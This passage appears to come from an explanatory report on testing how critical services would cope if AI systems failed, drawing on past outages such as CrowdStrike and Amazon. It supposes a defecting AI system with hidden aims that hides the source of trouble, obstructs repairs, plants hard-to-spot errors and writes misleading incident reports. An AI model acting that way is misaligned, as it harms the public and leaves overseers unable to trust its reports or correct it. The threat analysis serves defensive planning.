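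The hauliers have learned two things. If the other depots would also need seven days, the dispatcher's total score rises from 18 million to about 25 million, and it stays in first place. The call is more valuable, because the analysts' table has no link from freight to water.

A small exercise probably makes a service look more resilient than it is, because planners at the other five depots can help the sixth. They couldn't if the same model failed at all six. Switching off the model at every depot would test that, but it could also cause the harm the exercise is meant to prevent. The largest failures are safer to rehearse on paper, using the times measured in the small exercise.

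Amazon came close to a full-scale test after its outage, when it switched off the address automation worldwide until engineers could fix the fault. In its account, Amazon didn't describe the automation as AI or report how much extra work its staff had to do. Still, the decision suggests that even a very large operator can sometimes manage without a system it had considered crucial.

Switching a system off tests only what happens when it stops. To test for corruption, a bank could plant 100 known mistakes in a practice copy of the fraud checker's results and see how many its staff catch. If they catch 30, the bank learns that most mistakes of that kind would get through. A capable system's deliberate errors might be harder to spot than planted ones, so staff might catch fewer than 30% of them.

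### What accidents leave out

None of the five failures involved an AI system trying to do harm. The official inquiries and company accounts attribute them to accidents, and in November 2026 the authorities saw no sign of an attack. Other failures on record were caused by outside attackers whom the operators and their suppliers were trying to keep out. In both kinds of case, the people and systems inside the organisation were mostly working toward the same goals.

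Past recovery times are likely to underestimate how long recovery would take if an AI system tried to prolong the harm. Nobody was resisting the repairs in these outages. CrowdStrike withdrew its own faulty update and worked on the fix. Amazon's engineers found the source of the failure in 50 minutes, and it was still there when they went to repair it. L3Harris stabilized the FAA's network by blocking two sites, and the flood did not start again from a third. A defecting AI system might hide the source of the trouble, interfere with the repair or cause another failure somewhere else. If it also wrote the incident reports, people might fix the wrong thing.

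Accident data don't set a lower limit on the harm from every defection, because a system seeking influence may prefer to keep the electricity on and could cause less disruption than an ordinary storm. Outage records also contain little evidence about steering or quiet corruption, since they usually include an event only when a service visibly fails. Even a perfect back-test would therefore mainly support the part of the ranking that covers stopping.

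The mismatch in the CrowdStrike case existed for about five months, through testing and several successful updates, and had no effect until an update used the missing field. Although the fault was accidental, it shows that months of normal operation can be weak evidence that a system is safe under conditions it hasn't met yet. An AI system with hidden aims could also choose the conditions under which it acts on them.

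Past recoveries also relied on people who knew how to restore service, such as the engineers who restarted the Spanish and Portuguese grids. Before using a recovery time from an old inquiry, an analyst should check whether the operator still employs anyone who could recover as quickly.
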